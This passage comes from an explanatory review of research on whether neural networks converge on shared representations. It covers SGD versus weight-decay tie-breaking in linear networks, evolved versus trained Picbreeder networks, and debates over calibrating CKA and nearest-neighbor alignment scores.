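If weight decay breaks the ties instead, two networks with different views generally learn different representations. For example, suppose two two-layer networks must both output x = (x₁, x₂). Network A receives x, and network B receives Zx = (4x₁, x₂), where Z = diag(4, 1).

Network A's two matrices must multiply to the identity. The smallest weights that achieve this are W₁ = W₂ = I, up to a rotation, so its hidden vector is x. Network B has to undo the stretching, so its matrices must multiply to diag(1/4, 1). The total of the squared weights is smallest when the layers share the work equally, with W₁ = W₂ = diag(1/2, 1). Its hidden vector is then

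$$W_1 Z x = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)\,x = (2x_1, x_2).$$

The kernels differ because an item at (0, 0) is closer to one at (1, 0) than to one at (0, 1.5) in network A, but closer to the one at (0, 1.5) in network B.

Now let SGD's gradient penalty break the tie, with inputs and label noise that both have variance 1 in each direction. For network B, the penalty is proportional to

$$2\,\|H\|^2 + 17\,\|W_2\|^2,$$

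where H = W₁Z is the matrix that turns x into the hidden vector, and ‖·‖² adds up a matrix's squared entries. The 2 is the average squared length of the noise, and the 17 is that of network B's input (16 + 1). Since W₂H must be the identity, the minimum is at H = 1.71·I, up to a rotation. Network A has 2 in place of 17, which gives H = I. The hidden vectors are therefore 1.71x and x, and the kernels match except for a constant factor.

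| Network B's solution | Hidden vector | Sum of squared weights | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | (2x₁, x₂) | 2.5 | 31.3 |
| Smallest gradients | (1.71x₁, 1.71x₂) | 3.8 | 23.3 |

Both solutions compute exactly the same function, and each is the simpler one by its own measure.

### Does the proof count against simplicity?

Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three causes proposed in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" operates in their model. The model involves no multitasking, and they count all the competing solutions as equal in capacity and simplicity because those solutions compute the same function. They attribute the agreement to symmetry, meaning the freedom to insert T, together with a training method that favors one of the resulting solutions.

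The conclusion holds if "simple" describes the function. But Ziyin and Chuang write that the gradient penalty encourages representations and gradients to be "as simple as possible", and a footnote defines simple as having a small norm, or size. Such a pressure belongs to R(f) in the training formula, where Huh and colleagues put simplicity bias. One can therefore also read the proof as an example of implicit regularization producing convergence, if simplicity is measured by how small the representations and gradients are.

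Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that whether simple solutions look alike inside depends on how simplicity is defined. They worked out all the lowest-loss solutions of two-layer linear networks. Requiring the simplest function, in the sense of the smallest overall matrix W₂W₁, left the hidden layer almost entirely free. In a task about placing items in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. But requiring the smallest weights left only one possible kernel, as did requiring the smallest hidden vectors and output weights together.

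Weight decay makes two-layer linear networks agree when they receive the same inputs, but not when they receive different views, because the smallest-weight kernel depends on how the inputs are stretched. By Braun and colleagues' formulas, the kernel of the solution with the smallest hidden vectors and output weights does not change under an invertible change of inputs. In the worked case, choosing that solution would give both networks a hidden vector proportional to x, as SGD does.

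Results on flatness, the property behind Wilson's volume argument, are mixed. Braun and colleagues found that networks that withstand random changes to their weights have little freedom in their hidden layers, but that withstanding noisy inputs doesn't limit this freedom in the same way. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) calculated that SGD's solution in a two-layer linear network is also the flattest if the label noise is equally strong in every direction, but can be much sharper than necessary if the noise is uneven.

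Even on the broad reading, the proof supports only part of the simplicity bias hypothesis. It works for any network wide enough to express the target, and it does not require the preference to grow with the network. It therefore gives no reason to expect alignment to rise with size.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes that prediction errors are noise unrelated to the input and that an invertible matrix can turn one view into the other. Photographs and captions don't meet the second condition, because a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. Ziyin and Chuang show that agreement also fails if each view has features of its own that affect the labels, or if the two networks' labels undergo different transformations. It also fails if training follows the average loss in infinitely small steps, since the result then depends on the starting weights. If the shared solution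 is very sharp, SGD may be unable to reach it with realistic step sizes.

Some of the result carries over to nonlinear networks. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, after scrambling the second network's images with a random matrix. Every layer of one network aligned almost perfectly with every layer of the other, both in linear networks and in networks with the tanh activation function. In two-layer networks, including ReLU ones, strong weight decay eliminated the alignment. When SGD noise and weight decay act together, the theory predicts a compromise between their effects.

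The match between all layers is a sign of how special the model is. Ziyin and Chuang explain that the middle layers of these linear networks do little meaningful computation, so there is little that could differ between them. Most layers of a large language model presumably do more.

### The same picture from two different interiors

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues found two networks that draw the same picture but have very different internal representations. Each is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so running it over all pixels draws an image. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so one can view its activity as an image too.

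One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, then replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network to reproduce the skull. The new picture looked identical, and the training could in principle have arrived at the evolved weights.

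Training produced a different internal structure. The evolved network has left-right symmetry in its early layers, separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth, and only 24 distinct activity patterns. The trained network builds the two halves of the skull separately from irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation and the evolved network's a unified factored representation. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, and the disorder persisted when they trained ReLU networks.

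Since kernels ignore rotations, the trained network might look disorderly only because its order lies along unusual directions. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replotting each layer along its directions of greatest variation, but the layers looked only slightly more orderly. Changing weights along random directions still distorted the picture.

The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that gradient training finds the simplest internal structure available. It also conflicts with a simple extension of the volume argument. Even if simple functions take up much of the space of possible weights, a tidy way of computing a given function can be rare. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims that unified factored representations are rare in this sense, and concludes that most current learning algorithms are likely to miss them.

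The test compares a trained network with an evolved one, but the simplicity bias hypothesis concerns pairs of trained networks. Two trained skull networks might be untidy in similar ways, and the comparison uses pictures of the units rather than an alignment score. Kumar and colleagues also trained on all the pixels at once, so there was no sampling noise, and the target colors had no label noise. If a network fits such a target exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so the penalty in Ziyin and Chuang's proof cannot favor one exact solution over another.

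Learning a single image is also a very narrow task. Nothing in it rewards a network for representing symmetry once instead of twice, while a large model trained on many faces or skulls might be more efficient if it represented symmetry only once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and propose testing it by training one network on two, four, eight or more skulls. They also describe a case in which GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from its answers whether it used one method for both or had learned more separate methods.

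A test on single images can't show how common disorderly internal structure is in large models. If training alone doesn't produce orderly structure, engineers could explicitly encourage it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra loss term, learned by a separate network, that rewards regular activity patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. This would be explicit regularization, with a measure of simplicity modeled on a chosen set of examples.

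## Comparisons of trained networks and what they show about the cause

Small networks can show whether a preference for simplicity can produce agreement. We have to compare networks trained on real data to learn how much agreement there is to explain and whether simplicity is a likely cause.

### The 2024 measurements

The largest comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* covers 78 vision models. Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbor score, with k = 10, to measure how similarly the models represented 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how well they did on 19 other image tasks. The more tasks the models in a group could solve, the more similar their representations were.

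These groups reflect competence, which is not the same as size. Of the 78 models, 49 have the same 18-layer design and differ in their training images, many of which are synthetic. Capacity, or a simplicity bias that grows with size, therefore can't explain why some of these 49 agree more than others.

Model size varies more in the comparison of language and vision models, which used the 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, with scores peaking at 0.16. More detailed captions also raised the score.

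The choice of score mattered. Huh and colleagues had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two kernels K and L over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L \rangle}{\|\bar K\|\,\|\bar L\|}.$$

The bars mean that averages have been subtracted, and the product is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score works like a correlation between two tables and runs from 0 to 1. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind. It argues that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two networks agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The trend became clearer as the comparison was gradually narrowed from all pairs to close neighbors only.

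None of these trends can separate the effect of capacity from that of simplicity bias. A larger model has more capacity and, by hypothesis, a stronger simplicity bias, and each should raise alignment. Better models have often seen more data as well, which is a third possible cause.

### Corrections for width and depth

Part of the trend may come from how researchers compute the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper networks can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated.

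Width affects CKA because a vector of several thousand numbers can be nearly orthogonal to the vectors of all the other items. Each kernel then consists mostly of its diagonal, which compares each item with itself, and CKA counts the match between the two diagonals as agreement. If two unrelated representations each vary equally along 100 directions, their expected CKA over 1,024 items is about 0.10, and with 500 directions it is about 0.49.

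Depth matters because the score comes from the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to choose from, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

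$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, and a large one has 0.60 and 0.46. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.29 to 0.26.

Neighbor scores hardly need the correction for width. If the two networks' neighbor lists are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbors in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other network's list, where n is the number of items. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected score is just under 0.01, so the peak score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

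Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the models matched in which items are neighbors but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on local neighborhoods.

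### Is the global trend really gone?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that agrees best. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the best score does, the calibrated score levels off or falls.

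They tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
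| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The Pythia family was the only one in which the raw score grew faster than the threshold and the only one in which the trend persisted. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a layer fixed in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

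Their explanation doesn't account for all the results. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would persist if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each in this test, too few for a statistically significant trend.

The neighbor trend also depends on such choices. The 2024 comparison cut off unusually large entries in each vector before measuring distances. With this step, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbor score in BLOOMZ at middle depth. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbor score also depends on the size of the test set. When they increased it from 256 to 16,384 pictures and kept k at 10, the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The ten nearest items lie closer together in a larger collection, so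 the networks have to match on finer distinctions. Relative to chance, however, the score rose from about 2 times the expected level to about 14 times.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate position. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap still rises with model capacity, while agreement on the lengths of the links is much weaker. The paper interprets this as global convergence. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of the shared ones, so most of the overlap is local agreement.

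If networks come to agree only on neighbors, the "smaller solution space" of the simplicity bias hypothesis is smaller only in how similar items are grouped, and the overall arrangement can still vary. A bias strong enough to pick out a single kernel, as some do in linear networks, would predict more agreement than that. So would the analysis of idealized contrastive learners in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which the learners end up with the same kernel. If global agreement also rises, the measurements fit a shrinking solution space better, although capacity or shared data could still be the cause.

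Neither result would measure the solution space directly. Seeing how much solutions vary at a given size requires training many copies of the same network, as Nielsen and colleagues did with toy networks of different widths. The comparisons of language and vision models mostly use one trained model of each size in a family.

### Tasks, data and shared architecture

To test possible causes separately, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and controlled how much their training had in common. The networks included image classifiers, image generators and small language models. They measured similarity mainly with CKA.

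In the experiments on data, the two networks were trained on the same task with the same number of examples, but the share of examples they had in common ranged from none to all. Alignment rose with this overlap, apart from a few exceptions among the image generators. It rose both on new data of the same kind as the training data and on quite different data.

Separating the effect of tasks from that of data was harder, because a network that learns more classes normally also sees more images. Li and colleagues therefore trained both networks on the same images, which varied in shape, digit and color, and changed only the labels. With no task overlap, one network learned the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared, and with full overlap both learned all three. Alignment again rose as task overlap increased.

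This is direct evidence that shared tasks can produce agreement, but the tasks also became harder as they became more alike. The networks had to distinguish 8 and 10 classes with no overlap, and 800 each with full overlap. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having the same task from the effect of having a hard one, which is the effect the multitask scaling hypothesis is about. In another set of experiments, where shared classes also meant shared pictures, two of the image classifiers agreed less on familiar data as the overlap grew.

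Li and colleagues did not vary simplicity bias. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture, so whatever bias that architecture has was present at every level of overlap. Tasks and data can evidently raise alignment without a stronger simplicity bias, but the experiments don't show whether they could do so without any such bias.

The amount of training data may also explain why better models have more similar representations. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat each representation as a common signal distorted by the model's own biases and by noise that shrinks as the network sees more examples. If so, representations of common words should be more similar across models than those of rare words, and they are. Their results suggest that the noise is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency,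 as expected when averaging over samples. Larger models usually train on more data, so on this account they would converge even if their preference for simplicity stayed the same.

Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that the effect of width is an artifact. In their model, a representation is a sum of directions that stand for an object's attributes, such as "animal" or "red". A wider network has more room to keep these directions from interfering with one another, so it can represent the common signal more accurately. Calibration might therefore remove some real agreement.

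Shared architecture is another possible cause of similarity between networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, before and after training. The models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Their average neighbor score with k = 5 was also higher before training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Unrelated neighbor lists would score about 0.006. Usama and Chang conclude that language models start out similar because they are built from the same components, and that training makes them less similar.

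The size of this effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, trained models have an average CKA of 0.83 on easy problems and 0.90 on hard ones, about as high as the untrained models, and Usama and Chang do not explain the difference. The finding also casts less doubt on comparisons between pictures and captions. Two untrained language models reading the same texts probably both give similar vectors to texts that share many words, whereas a photograph and its caption have no such surface features in common.

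The result is ambiguous for the simplicity bias hypothesis. Teney and colleagues found that common components make random networks compute simple functions, so similarity before training could come from a shared simplicity bias. But that bias would come from the components and would not have to grow with size. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that researchers' preferences could also make models more alike, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers favor designs that run well on existing hardware and often aim for human-like performance.

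### Varying the regularization

Shi and colleagues came close to testing simplicity itself. They changed the regularization of linear autoencoders, which compress an input into a shorter vector and then reconstruct it, and measured agreement between independently trained networks. As in Ziyin and Chuang's proof, many different hidden representations give the same output.

Shi and colleagues compared pairs of networks by their neighbors, distances and CKA. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met the standard for agreement on any of these measures. In the limit of infinite data, none of 500 pairs agreed. Agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples upward when training used weight decay, when it started from very small weights, or when the two layers had to use the same weights.

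The task and the network's basic form stayed the same, so regularization caused the difference. This supports the general idea that R(f) can make separate networks more alike. But Shi and colleagues describe the effect as choosing among equivalent solutions and don't call it simplicity. They varied the training method and the amount of data, so their results leave open whether larger networks have a stronger bias.

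The effect was weaker in nonlinear networks trained on small synthetic images, where Shi and colleagues compared nine numbers computed just before the output. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on both distances and neighbors. Without weight decay, the distances differed more than the networks' outputs did, but to the researchers' surprise, the neighbors still agreed in all 96 pairs. Regularization mattered for distances here, while the most robust evidence of convergence in large models concerns neighbors.

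### Would simple agreement be agreement on reality?

Even if simplicity does make networks represent inputs similarly, the similarity might be limited to the easy features they learn. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network got both right every time, even on new inputs. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

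Similarity scores mostly reflect what varies most in the representations. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard tasks scored as less similar to each other than to networks trained on several easy tasks, even though the latter could not do the hard tasks. One reason is that networks learn easy features first. Another is that a hard feature can have several natural representations. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on can draw the boundaries between cases in different ways, and these give different kernels.

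Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the systems researchers compare may be converging mainly on the easiest features, whether or not those matter most to what the systems do. This would be a simplicity bias, but it would make the networks seem more alike than they are. Some of Usama and Chang's results are consistent with this. Except in mathematics, their language models had more similar representations on problems most of them got wrong than on problems most of them solved.

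Lampinen and colleagues also offer a more favorable explanation. Learning systems may converge because only some solutions are efficient to compute, produce the required behavior and can be reached by training. Shared representations would then show something general about learning, but not necessarily about the world being learned.

If simplicity selects the representation that networks share, the Platonic thesis also needs simplicity to be a guide to the truth. The paper offers little support for this beyond its conjecture that the laws of nature are simple. Simple laws would not be enough, because a short description in physics need not be a simple function for a neural network. The laws also explain little about which photographs people take or how they caption them, so the simplest fit to shared data could be a good summary of how people record the world. More data can move networks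 away from a misleading shortcut, but Marty and colleagues' networks switched to using watermarks when those predicted the answer better.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog or a horse in bad light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. Two networks that responded this way would be perfectly aligned in either case, so measuring their alignment wouldn't settle what the state represents. Landau and Keren argue that one also has to know what the rest of the network uses the state for.

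*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that a simple solution can fail to represent the world accurately. It predicts that special-purpose systems will use shortcuts, which may be more efficient and will matter more if energy and computing power become scarce. In those systems, a preference for economical solutions would lead away from a shared model of the world.
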